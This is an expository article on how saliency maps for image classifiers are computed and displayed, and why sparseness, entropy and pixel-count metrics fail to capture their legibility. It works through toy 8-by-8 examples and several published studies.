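# Measuring the legibility of saliency maps

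## Saliency maps and what it means to read one

A saliency map is a picture that shows which parts of an image mattered to a computer model's output. Researchers mostly make these maps for image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a photograph and return a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". A classifier has millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why it gave a particular answer. A developer or a doctor can instead look at a saliency map laid over the photograph.

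A saliency map can fail by marking pixels that the model did not use, or by marking the right pixels so confusingly that nobody can make them out. Explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops these tools, has many tests for the first failure. The second is harder to quantify. It concerns legibility, which is how easily a viewer can make out the marks and regions in an explanation, before asking what they mean.

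### From the model to the screen

One example in *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) is a photograph of a gazelle. A classifier computes a score for every class, and "gazelle" scores highest. A second program then works back from that score and gives each pixel a number for its importance, called its attribution. Together, the attributions make up the saliency map, also called an attribution map. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the map contains 50,176 attributions.

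The numbers still have to be turned into colours, which Smilkov and colleagues call "surprisingly nuanced". Many methods produce both positive and negative attributions, and the programmer must choose between colouring the two signs differently and showing only the absolute value. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A few pixels usually have values far above the rest, and on an ordinary colour scale they can leave everything else almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. A colormap, which assigns a colour to each number, then turns the grid into a heatmap. Rendering the same attributions differently can leave the viewer with a quite different impression.

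For the gazelle, the result was a dark field with light specks all over it, which matched the animal only roughly.

### Six ways to compute attributions

The specks came from the plain gradient, the method that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. *AttributionLab* (2023) credits the same paper with the name "saliency map". A pixel's attribution is |∂S/∂x|, which measures how much the class score S changes for a tiny change in the pixel value x. Colour images have three values per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three results.

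A gradient can be zero at a pixel that matters, because the score may already have levelled off. Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and moves in small steps to the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in value. These attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline.

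To reduce the specks, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes a gradient map, repeats this about 50 times and averages the maps.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which likewise gives each input feature an importance value for a single prediction. The idea comes from the theory of cost sharing. A pixel's importance is the change in output when that pixel is switched from its baseline to its real value, averaged over every possible order of switching the pixels one at a time. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 factorial possible orders, so programs approximate the average. One approximation, GradientSHAP, uses gradients at randomly sampled points.

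Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the output score among the input pixels. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron passes its share of the score back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Variants of LRP use different sharing rules. LRP-ε keeps the proportional rule but adds a small term to prevent division by zero, while "composites" apply different rules in different parts of the network.

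Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), traces gradients back only to the last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image a learned feature appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids, sets negative sums to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

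### Why some maps are speckled and others blurred

*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) shows two maps of the same picture of a fireboat, a grainy one from Integrated Gradients and a smoother one from Grad-CAM. The grain starts with the gradient, because ordinary training does not make the gradients of neighbouring pixels similar. Smilkov and colleagues showed that when they shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see, the partial derivatives at a single pixel changed sharply, although the predicted class stayed the same. Gradients also get noisier with depth. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), the gradients of a plain 50-layer network are indistinguishable from white noise, while those of residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, keep some structure.

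Part of the speckle comes from how classifiers shrink the image as they process it. They often use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, only the position that supplied that value receives any gradient. Convolutions that move their filter two pixels at a time also leave a pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 16-by-16 image made entirely of ones and a 2-by-2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels of every 2-by-2 block and −1 at the fourth, so a uniform image produces a regular checkerboard.

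Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found the same effect in full-sized networks. Fine-grained variation in the gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling step of a ResNet50, a standard residual network, while a version with average-pooling clearly diverged from this pattern. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend to the trained one, so at least some of this variation does not come from training.

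Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP build their maps from these gradients, so their maps are grainy too. SmoothGrad removes much of the grain by averaging, but still gives every pixel its own value. *ECQx* (2021) explains that the basic rule of LRP-ε gives results close to the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, so LRP-ε belongs in the same group. Other LRP rules produce visibly less noise.

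Grad-CAM maps are smooth because their resolution is low. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues first used had a 14-by-14 grid, and *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality* (Mesgari, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 by 7 as typical. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation expands 49 values to 50,176. The resulting blobs are easy to see but lack detail. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map can locate a cat but does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. The cat's stripes appear only when they combine the map with a pixel-level method.

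### Legibility, readability and interpretability

Making out a blob is only the start of understanding it. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, separate the stages in a model they call CUE, for Cognitive Understanding of Explanations. They borrow from the study of text, where a page in large type can be perfectly legible and still hard to read because the language is dense. CUE pairs three properties of an explanation with three processes in the viewer:

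| Property of the explanation | What it supports in the viewer | Good example | Poor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Perception: making out the elements | Heatmap in strong red and blue with sharp boundaries | Overlapping pastels, such as yellow on white |
| Readability | Comprehension: taking in content and structure | Decision tree of five layers or fewer | Tree with more than 20 nested branches |
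| Interpretability | Interpretation: reasoning about why the model gave its output | "Loan denied because income is $5k below threshold" | "Model output reflects input patterns" |

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "tench", a kind of fish, and LRP produces a heatmap. The viewer first notices a red region in the centre. A viewer who is familiar with heatmaps then knows that red stands for high relevance. To conclude anything about the classifier, the viewer also needs some knowledge of the model, its training data and LRP itself. Legibility is necessary for the two later steps but doesn't guarantee either.

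Labarta and colleagues tested CUE in March 2025 with 455 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 with colour blindness. Each participant judged 16 images with heatmaps from one method (LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME, which perturbs the input) in three colormaps. The colormaps were BWR (blue-white-red), Coolwarm, and Cividis, which was designed with colour-blind readers in mind. Participants decided whether the model's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, their effort and the efficiency of the explanation.

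Participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, with an average confidence of 73%. Recall was 0.70 and specificity 0.33, so they gave the same answer, presumably "correct", in about two cases out of three whether or not it was true. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without impairments, but those with impairments reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. The efficiency gap was wider with Cividis, a colormap for colour-blind readers, than with BWR (rank-biserial correlations of 0.52 and 0.25), and widest with Coolwarm (0.69). A correlation of 0 means no difference between the groups, and 1 means complete separation.

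Labarta and colleagues interpret the results as support for CUE because poor legibility made the task more laborious while performance held steady. But accuracy was near chance and had little room to fall, so its steadiness is weak support for that interpretation. They also conclude that the choice of colormap made no difference to accuracy, but the tests they report compare impaired with unimpaired participants under each colormap, not the colormaps with one another. Participants did not have to point out or outline a region, so self-reported effort served as the proxy for legibility. The study does show that display can affect how hard people find a heatmap. It does not show how the arrangement of the marked pixels affects them, because only the colours varied.

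### A clear map can be wrong and a speckled one right

A saliency map is correct if it shows what the model used. Researchers test this mainly by measuring faithfulness, which is whether changing the marked pixels changes the output accordingly. A map can be correct but hard to read, or easy to read but incorrect.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a classifier that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They permanently set to zero all the weights that carried information from the lower nine of fourteen rows in the last convolutional layer. As a result, a band 54 pixels high, 24% of the image, had no influence on the output. The network still ranked the right class in its top five 87.0% of the time. They then stacked two pictures of the same class, one in the usable part and one reaching into the band with no influence, and Grad-CAM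 highlighted objects in both. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature grid a single weight for the whole image, so a feature that counts at the top is also highlighted at the bottom. The highlighted object at the bottom belongs to the right class, so the viewer has no reason to doubt the map.

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents the opposite case. Carter and colleagues took small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and removed pixels step by step, choosing those whose removal least reduced the model's confidence, until 5% remained. One network classified these remnants with 94.8% accuracy, against 95.2% for whole images and about 10%, which is chance, for a random 5% of the pixels. Four people who tried to name the objects in 100 such remnants reached only 19.2% accuracy. A map that marked just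 these pixels would look meaningless to a person, but it would accurately show pixels that were sufficient for the model's answer. They are not necessarily the pixels the model used, since a second search procedure found different subsets that were also sufficient. Even so, Carter and colleagues reasonably argue that a faithful method should output such patterns, however senseless they look.

Speckle in a saliency map may be an artifact of max-pooling or real evidence about the model, and a viewer cannot tell which by looking. Smilkov and colleagues left the question open in 2017, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain. A measure of legibility can therefore count speckle as a difficulty for the viewer, but there are no grounds for counting it as an error.

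### Measuring legibility without viewers

The direct way to measure legibility is to show people maps and record what they can make out. In early work, researchers judged the maps themselves. Smilkov and colleagues, for example, inspected 200 images and reported which method looked most coherent. Proper studies take a lot of work. Labarta and colleagues collected about 7,000 judgements to examine a single feature of the display. Mesgari and colleagues compared 17 pairings of method and network on 250 images each, or 4,250 maps. If they had used human judges, they would have needed another round of viewing for every new setting.

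Researchers therefore compute substitutes. Some summarise only the attribution values, for instance by their entropy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) runs a 3-by-3 filter over the map to estimate the noise variance σ² and reports −log₁₀(σ²), so each extra point means a tenfold lower variance. Mesgari and colleagues propose Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C), which is higher for maps whose strongest pixels lie close together in a small area.

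Every substitute relies on a guess about perception, such as that fluctuation between neighbouring pixels bothers viewers, or that a few tight clusters are easier to take in than many loose ones. Only experiments with viewers can confirm such a guess. Mesgari and colleagues leave that experiment for MST-C to future work.

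## Sparseness, entropy and pixel counts, and what they leave out

Most of the scores that researchers compute in place of a viewing test are simple statistics of the attribution values. A program flattens the map into a list of attributions, and a formula turns the list into a single number. The score does not depend on where the pixels lie or which ones are next to each other.

The approach suits data that have no layout. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use a loan application to explain why they measure sparseness. Customers, data scientists and regulators want simple reasons for a decision, so only the features that really matter should receive large attributions. Two of the four datasets in their experiments are tables, one about mushrooms and one about spam e-mail. The order of columns in a table is arbitrary,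 so a formula that ignores it loses nothing. In a photograph, however, a viewer has to make out edges and regions, which are made up of neighbouring pixels.

### Three maps to try the formulas on

An 8-by-8 pixel grid is enough to show the difficulty. In each map below, 16 pixels have an attribution of 1 (#) and the other 48 have 0 (·).

```
       A                   B                   C
· · · · · · · ·     # · # · # · # ·     · · · · · · · ·
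· · · · · · · ·     · · · · · · · ·     · · · · · · · ·
· · # # # # · ·     # · # · # · # ·     # # · · · · # #
· · # # # # · ·     · · · · · · · ·     # # · · · · # #
· · # # # # · ·     # · # · # · # ·     # # · · · · # #
· · # # # # · ·     · · · · · · · ·     # # · · · · # #
· · · · · · · ·     # · # · # · # ·     · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · ·     · · · · · · · ·     · · · · · · · ·
```

Map A is a solid block of 4 by 4 pixels. Map B consists of single dots two pixels apart in both directions. Map C has two blocks, each four pixels high and two wide, at the left and right edges. Someone might describe them as "a square in the middle", "a grid of dots" and "a bar on each side". Whether B is harder to make out than A would have to be tested with viewers, and regular dots are probably easier to take in than the irregular speckle of a gradient map. But a measure of legibility should at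 least be able to give these maps different scores.

### Sparseness

Economists use the Gini index to measure how unequally a population shares its income. Sparseness is the Gini index of the absolute attributions, and it is high if a few pixels hold most of the total. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a paper on AI systems in vehicles, gives the formula as

G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (a₍ₖ₎ / T) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

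where d is the number of pixels, a₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest absolute attribution and T is the sum of them all. The program sorts the values from smallest to largest and divides each by the total to get its share. It then multiplies each share by a weight, which falls from almost 1 for the smallest value to almost 0 for the largest. The index is 1 minus twice the sum of these products.

In maps A, B and C, the sixteen non-zero values take ranks 49 to 64, and each has a share of 1/16. Their weights add up to 2, so the sum of the products is 2/16, or 0.125, and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. Higher values mean a sparser map. A map with the same value everywhere scores 0. A map with a single non-zero pixel scores 1 − 1/d, which is 0.984 on this grid and 0.99998 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

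The index can also be written without any sorting. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses a version that adds up the differences between all pairs of attributions:

2G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (d × T)

The formula compares the top-left pixel with the bottom-right pixel in exactly the same way as with its immediate neighbour. The same paper contrasts the formula with total variation, an image penalty that sums only the differences between adjacent pixels. Total variation over horizontal and vertical neighbours is 16 for map A and 56 for map B.

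Chalasani and colleagues wanted to know what adversarial training does to a model's attributions, not how well people see a map. This training uses images that a program has altered slightly in the way most likely to cause an error. The resulting models had much sparser attributions, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In one example from the paper, two models both recognise a bird, but the Integrated Gradients map for the adversarially trained model is visibly sparser.

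Later papers make a stronger claim about the index. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), which examines networks with some of their weights removed, equates higher values with comprehensible saliency maps. *Smaller is Better* makes the same link and counts it as an advantage that such formulas need no human validation. For a list of reasons behind a loan decision, the link is plausible up to a point, because three reasons are easier to remember than thirty. For an image, it fails at the extreme, because a map with one bright pixel gets the best possible score even though one pixel out of 50,176 is easy to miss on a screen.

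### Complexity

The second common measure goes by the name Complexity, and lower values are better. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the Shannon entropy of the pixels' shares of the total attribution:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|  and  H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Sparseness matters because an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful to the model but too difficult for the user, especially if there are many features. The simplest explanation uses a single feature and has an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest when every pixel in the map has the same share. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, gives this upper bound as the logarithm of the number of features. It calls the measure sparsity, although the value rises as the explanation gets less sparse. The bound is 4.16 for 64 pixels and 10.82 for 50,176.

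Each bright pixel in maps A, B and C has a share of 1/16, so all three maps have an entropy of ln 16, or 2.77.

Entropy is easier to picture as e^H, the number of equally strong pixels that would produce the same entropy. In the example, that number is 16. Mesgari and colleagues show two Integrated Gradients maps with entropies of 9.13 and 9.21, which correspond to about 9,200 and 10,000 equally strong pixels out of 50,176. They chose the pair because the scores are close but the pixels are arranged in noticeably different ways.

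Researchers use entropy for the same reason in language models, where the features are words or parts of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts it because people can process only a limited amount of information at once, so the important items ought to stand out from the rest. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, calls this definition of complexity convenient to compute but leaves open whether it matches what people consider complex.

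### Maximum over mean

Two popular tests of faithfulness hide or reveal an image's pixels in order of importance and record how the class score changes. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, pointed out that these tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so a map's appearance can change greatly without affecting its result. They showed this with one map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, by sharpening its contrast in steps that preserved the ranking. The map looked more and more focused, but both test scores stayed the same.

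Their remedy is the ratio of the largest value to the average. They first rescale the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

S′ = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)  and  Sparsity = 1 / mean(S′)

A higher ratio indicates a narrower focus. The ratio runs from just above 1, when nearly every pixel is at the maximum, to the number of pixels, when only one differs from 0. A flat map has no score, since the rescaling would divide by zero. Maps A, B and C have a mean of 0.25 and so a ratio of 4. In a benchmark on photographs of birds, Grad-CAM scored 5.28, so the average pixel had 19% of the maximum brightness. The most focused system scored 16.02 and the least focused 2.18.

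The ratio depends heavily on the strongest pixel. If one pixel of map A rises from 1 to 2, the ratio goes from 4 to 7.5, while the Gini index moves only from 0.75 to 0.76 and the entropy from 2.77 to 2.75. Programmers often cap such extreme values before display, so a ratio computed before capping can depend on a difference that the viewer never sees.

Negative attributions also distort the ratio, because rescaling turns the most negative value into 0 and an attribution of 0 into a value between 0 and 1. If a map runs from −1 to 1 and most pixels are close to 0, its average after rescaling is about 0.5 and its ratio about 2, however few pixels stand out. The program has to take absolute values before rescaling, as the formulas for Sparseness and Complexity already do.

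In discussing the ratio, Gomez and colleagues wrote that one could argue a precise focus makes a map easier to understand, but that only an experiment with users would show to what extent this is true. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detection, presents the same ratio without that reservation, saying that a high value "enhances explanatory clarity and ease of comprehension".

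### Counting pixels

The most direct way to measure how much a map marks is to count the marked pixels. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) uses the number of non-zero attributions as one measure of complexity. In practice, hardly any pixel in a grainy map has an attribution of exactly zero, so a useful count needs a threshold.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, count the features whose share of the total exceeds a threshold ε and divide by the number of features:

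share = (number of features with |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ| > ε) / d

The result lies between 0 and 1, and lower values mean a more concise explanation. Maps A, B and C all score 25% when ε is below 1/16 and drop to 0% above that. The right ε also depends on image size. In a map of 50,176 pixels, the average share is about 0.00002, so a value of ε that works for a page of 200 words would discard almost everything.

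A percentile threshold avoids this problem but makes the count pointless, because if the top 20% of pixels are defined as salient, every map has the same proportion of salient pixels.

For maps that contain only zeros and ones, all four measures depend only on m, the number of bright pixels. Sparseness is 1 − m/d, Complexity is ln m, maximum over mean is d/m, and the share is m/d. The measures can rank maps differently only when the bright pixels differ in strength.

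| Measure | Range on an 8-by-8 grid | Simpler map has | Maps A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (Gini index) | 0 to 0.98 | higher value | 0.75 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 0 to 4.16 | lower value | 2.77 |
| Maximum over mean | 1.02 to 64 | higher value | 4 |
| Share above a threshold | 0% to 100% | lower value | 25% |

### Effective Complexity, in two forms

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also proposed a count that takes the model into account. Their starting point is that a user can ignore a feature if its effect is small, even when its attribution is not zero. To find out how many features a user can ignore, a program sorts them by absolute attribution and holds the top k at the values they have in the image. It lets all the others vary and measures how far the model's output strays from the original. Effective Complexity is the smallest k for which the expected loss stays below a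 tolerance ε:

k* = smallest k such that E[ loss(y*, f) | top k features fixed ] < ε

Here y* is the model's original output, and f is its output while the other features vary. The score runs from 1 to the number of features, and lower means simpler. It can't be calculated from map A, B or C alone because it also requires a model and a photograph.

Saifullah and colleagues measure the same quantity but work in the opposite direction, removing features from the least important upwards until the squared change in the output, relative to the original output, exceeds a threshold. The score is the proportion of features that remain.

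Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, has a measure that is also called "Effective Complexity" but seems to be a different calculation. Mesgari and colleagues used the Quantus version on two LRP maps of 50,176 pixels each and obtained scores of 50,172 and 50,176. Under the original definition, the first score would mean that the classifier's output stays close to the original only if all but four pixels remain fixed, which is hard to believe of any image classifier. The scores look much more like a count of pixels whose absolute attribution exceeds a very small threshold. If so, the Quantus version is a simple statistic like the count in *DocXEval*, and readers who see "Effective Complexity" in a paper need to check which calculation was used.

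Mesgari and colleagues present the pair as evidence that Effective Complexity misses structure, since the maps look different and have MST-C scores of 160.58 and 124.94. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Effective Complexity counts practically every pixel in both maps and is therefore close to its maximum. It would be almost the same for any two maps without exact zeros, whether they differed in shape, concentration or both.

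### Why shuffling changes nothing

Shuffling the 64 pixels of map A can produce map B, map C or any other of the roughly 490 trillion arrangements of its 16 bright pixels on the grid. All of them have a Sparseness of 0.75, a Complexity of 2.77, a maximum over mean of 4 and a share of 25%.

Shuffling the attributions does not change any of these measures, so F(πa) = F(a), where F is any of the measures, a is the list of attributions and πa is the same list in a new order. The entropy and the mean are built from sums, which are the same in any order. The maximum and the count do not depend on order either. The Gini index is computed by first sorting the values, which undoes the shuffling.

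Changing the threshold or the scale still gives every arrangement of the same pixels the same score. A threshold, a logarithm, a square, a cap at the 99th percentile and a division by the maximum all change each pixel according to its value, without regard to its neighbours, so shuffling the pixels before such a step gives the same list as shuffling them afterwards. Combining several measures does not help either. Even a neural network given the complete histogram of attributions would receive identical inputs for A, B and C.

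The formulas also use absolute values, so a pixel's sign doesn't affect the result. If half the bright pixels in map A were −1, in a chequered pattern, a red-and-blue display would show a chessboard instead of a plain red square, but Sparseness, Complexity and the share above a threshold would stay the same.

Only a step that mixes neighbouring pixels can break the pattern. If the program first averages each map over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, maps A and C have four full blocks and twelve empty ones, so their entropy falls to ln 4, or 1.39. Every block of map B contains one dot, so B becomes an even grey, with the highest entropy that sixteen blocks allow, 2.77. Averaging therefore separates B from the other two maps, but A and C still have the same score. The score also now depends on where the block boundaries fall. If the square in map A moves one pixel down and one to the right, its entropy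 after averaging rises from 1.39 to 2.08, although the square is no harder to see.

Real maps rarely match as exactly as the three examples, but some come close. In another pair from Mesgari and colleagues, one map scores 0.83 on Sparseness and 148.26 on MST-C, and the other scores 0.88 and 121.58, so the sparser map is less compact. They picked these pairs to make a point, so the pairs show that such cases occur but not how common they are.

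### What the argument does not cover

The original Effective Complexity depends on the model as well as the attributions. Shuffling the map changes which pixels rank highest, and so which ones the program holds fixed while it queries the model. This usually changes the score, because the model's output depends on some pixels more than others. The metric does not measure the shape that the pixels form.

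Carter and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 images to remnants that a network recognised but people mostly could not, which suggests that what is enough for a model can be far from enough for a person. A map that ranked the pixels of such a remnant first would probably have a very low Effective Complexity, since the model could do without the rest. The comparison is inexact because Carter and colleagues removed the other pixels, while Effective Complexity averages over the values they might take. Even so, a low score would not guarantee that a viewer could understand the map.

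The shuffling argument against the simple statistics is also limited in another way. It proves that maps with equal scores can have very different shapes, but not how often this happens, and attribution methods do not shuffle their pixels. A method that singles out one object will often produce a map that is both concentrated and in one piece. *READ* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining video models, measures concentration by the smallest share of the cells that holds half the attribution, and connectedness by the share of the strongest cells that have a strong neighbour. The new method came first on both measures for all three of the paper's datasets. Mesgari and colleagues likewise found that MST-C tends to rise with Sparseness. The correlation reached 0.85 for one combination of method and model.

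A simple statistic can stand in reasonably well for shape when the maps come from the same method and differ mainly in how much of the image they highlight. Using it to compare methods is riskier, because a pixel-level method and a coarse one can concentrate their attribution equally but arrange it quite differently.

### A forest that fills the picture

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, examined ten evaluation measures and five attribution methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images of land cover. They found another difficulty with measures such as Sparseness, which are based on the assumption that a good explanation marks only a small part of the image. That is reasonable for a photograph of a bird against the sky, but a forest or a field can cover the whole image.

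Klotz and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "forest" in which nearly every pixel is forest. One map comes from Occlusion, a method that covers the image patch by patch and records how much the class score drops. This map marks the forest evenly and has a Sparseness of 0.08. The other map, from LRP, marks a small area and scores 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the first map easy to interpret and the second compact but misleading, so in their view Sparseness ranks the wrong map higher.

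This example involves two separate judgements. The first is about legibility, and the case for it is good. An evenly coloured picture is about as easy to take in as a picture can be, yet a completely even map gets the worst possible Sparseness and entropy scores. Klotz and colleagues judged the map's legibility themselves rather than testing it with viewers, but few people would dispute their judgement.

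The example gives less support to the word "misleading", which is a claim about correctness. The example uses a reference map of where the forest is, but a classifier may need only part of a forest to recognise it. Klotz and colleagues note that a small region sometimes contains all the information needed for a correct classification. If this classifier relied on such a region, the LRP map would be correct to mark only that region.

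But the LRP map may also be unreliable. LRP divides a fixed total among the pixels, so a large region receives less per pixel than a small one. In an image with both farmland and a built-up area, attributions for the farmland reached only 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the built-up area, although the classifier gave the two classes similar scores. When the values are that low, stretching the map to the full colour scale can let a few outliers dominate it.

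The forest case differs from the shuffling problem because the two maps contain different values, and Sparseness scores them differently. The problem here is the assumption that marking less makes a map simpler. A measure that uses position can rest on the same assumption. MST-C gives a higher score when the salient pixels lie in a small area, so it too may score a small patch above an evenly marked forest.

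In the same study, DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through the network to individual pixels, had the highest average Sparseness on all three collections, between 0.60 and 0.71. Grad-CAM, whose large blobs are easy to make out, averaged between 0.43 and 0.57. Random noise came last, at 0.06 to 0.19, because its values are evenly distributed, not because its pixels are scattered. Noise made of a few bright specks on a black background would score as high as map B. Grad-CAM ranked first on average when measured by Entropy, so the choice between two measures of concentration can decide which method ranks first.

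Klotz and colleagues also tested how reliable the measures themselves are by adding mild or strong noise to the images or the models. The mild noise left the predicted class unchanged, so a reliable measure should give nearly the same scores as before. The strong noise changed the prediction, so the scores should change too. On a combined result where 1 is perfect, Complexity reached 0.63 and Sparseness 0.57. The best measure in the study, which tests whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly, reached 0.79. Complexity and Sparseness fell short mainly because their scores changed too little under the strong noise.

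That weakness is not obviously a fault in a measure of legibility. A map of a disrupted model can be just as easy to read as a map of an intact one, so a legibility score need not fall when the prediction changes. Klotz and colleagues, who were judging explanations as a whole, recommend caution with these measures whenever the class covers much of the image, and suggest adapting them to its size.

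### Still in use in 2026

Simple statistics remain popular partly because they are quick to compute. In tests by Klotz and colleagues, Sparseness and Complexity each took 0.06 seconds per map, while a faithfulness measure that repeatedly alters the image and reruns the model took 13 seconds. A catalogue of evaluation measures maintained by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes the size of an explanation as a common indicator of its complexity. It lists file size in bytes as a version that works for any kind of explanation.

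*DocXEval*, from October 2026, is a good example of current practice. Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight datasets of forms, receipts, reports and other documents, using four models and 17 evaluation measures. Four of these measure complexity: the Gini index, the entropy, the share above a threshold and the form of Effective Complexity that queries the model. They divide the entropy by its maximum, ln d, to make pages with different numbers of words comparable. On that scale, maps A, B and C would score 0.67.

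They add up the attributions within each word and each square image patch before applying the formulas. Otherwise, methods that cover or remove whole patches would score as simpler than methods that work pixel by pixel. They also consider words and patches more meaningful to a reader. Summing adds a little information about position, as the 2-by-2 blocks did for map B. But before anything is measured, it also removes much of what makes a pixel-level map hard to read, because positive and negative specks within a patch cancel out and all the maps end up equally coarse. The shuffling argument then applies to the patches, so ten strong patches score the same whether they are side by side or scattered over the image.

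Saifullah and colleagues checked whether the four measures rank explanations in a similar order. The Gini index, the entropy and the share above a threshold agreed moderately, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.66, where 1 would mean an identical order. Effective Complexity agreed very weakly with the first two and not at all with the third. They expected this because only Effective Complexity depends on how the model responds to altered inputs. The agreement among the other three suggests that they measure concentration consistently, but it is not evidence about legibility, because none of them takes into account how the pixels are arranged and no viewers took part.

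The Gini index also did not separate the methods well. Their average ranks differed widely, but the great majority of the differences were not statistically significant.

When Saifullah and colleagues wanted to know where on the page a model finds its evidence, they did use position. For each word that the model had to label, such as a price on a receipt, they calculated how far away the important words lay:

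S = √( Σᵢ aᵢ × [(xᵢ − xₜ)² + (yᵢ − yₜ)²] )

In this formula, xₜ and yₜ are the coordinates of the target word, xᵢ and yᵢ are those of every other word, and aᵢ are the positive attributions, scaled to sum to 1. Integrated Gradients had a considerably larger spread than Occlusion or raw attention on all four datasets with such labels. In the sample pages, it scattered importance over the entire document, while the other two marked a few words near the target. Saifullah and colleagues call the scattered maps difficult to interpret, but they use the spread only to study the model's behaviour and leave it out of their complexity scores.

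## How display, spread and grouping affect readers

The formulas for sparseness and entropy use attribution values, but viewers see only the colours that represent them. A programmer can change those colours a great deal without changing the values, so the results of any study of how people read saliency maps depend partly on how the maps are displayed.

Early work on this problem came from Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*. They set out four principles for a good display:

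- Graphical Integrity: the brightness of a pixel is proportional to its attribution.
- Coverage: the viewer can see a large share of the important features.
- Morphological Clarity: the marks have a clear form and do not look noisy.
- Layer Separation: the viewer can see both the marks and the photograph beneath them.

Of the four principles, only coverage was their own addition. The other three were already standard in visualization or computer vision research. Their main example shows that the principles conflict with one another.

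### Most of the attribution can be invisible

Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to compute a map for a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. They displayed the positive attributions by giving the strongest pixel a brightness of 255, the maximum on an ordinary screen, and every other pixel a brightness in proportion to its attribution. The water jets on the left of the photograph were visible, but the jets on the right and the boat itself stayed dark.

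The fireboat display looked much like a map of the 500 strongest pixels alone, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. Attribution was similarly spread out in other images. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, a display would have to show about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels to make 80% of the attribution visible.

So much of the attribution disappears because the pixels vary widely in strength. In the fireboat map, the strongest pixel is about 25 times as strong as the one that brings the running total, counted from strongest to weakest, to 75% of the attribution. If the strongest has a brightness of 255, the other has a brightness of about 10, which looks black.

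Clipping narrows this range by lowering every value above the 99th percentile to that percentile, the same cap that Smilkov and colleagues used. The ratio falls from 25 to 5, and the pixel that completes the 75% now has a brightness of about 50, which a viewer can see. But the top 1% of pixels now all look equally strong, so clipping improves Coverage but loses some Graphical Integrity.

Clipping doesn't move pixels or change which ones are in the top 20%. A measure that starts from the salient pixels therefore gives the literal and clipped maps of the fireboat the same score, although a viewer can make out far more in one than in the other.

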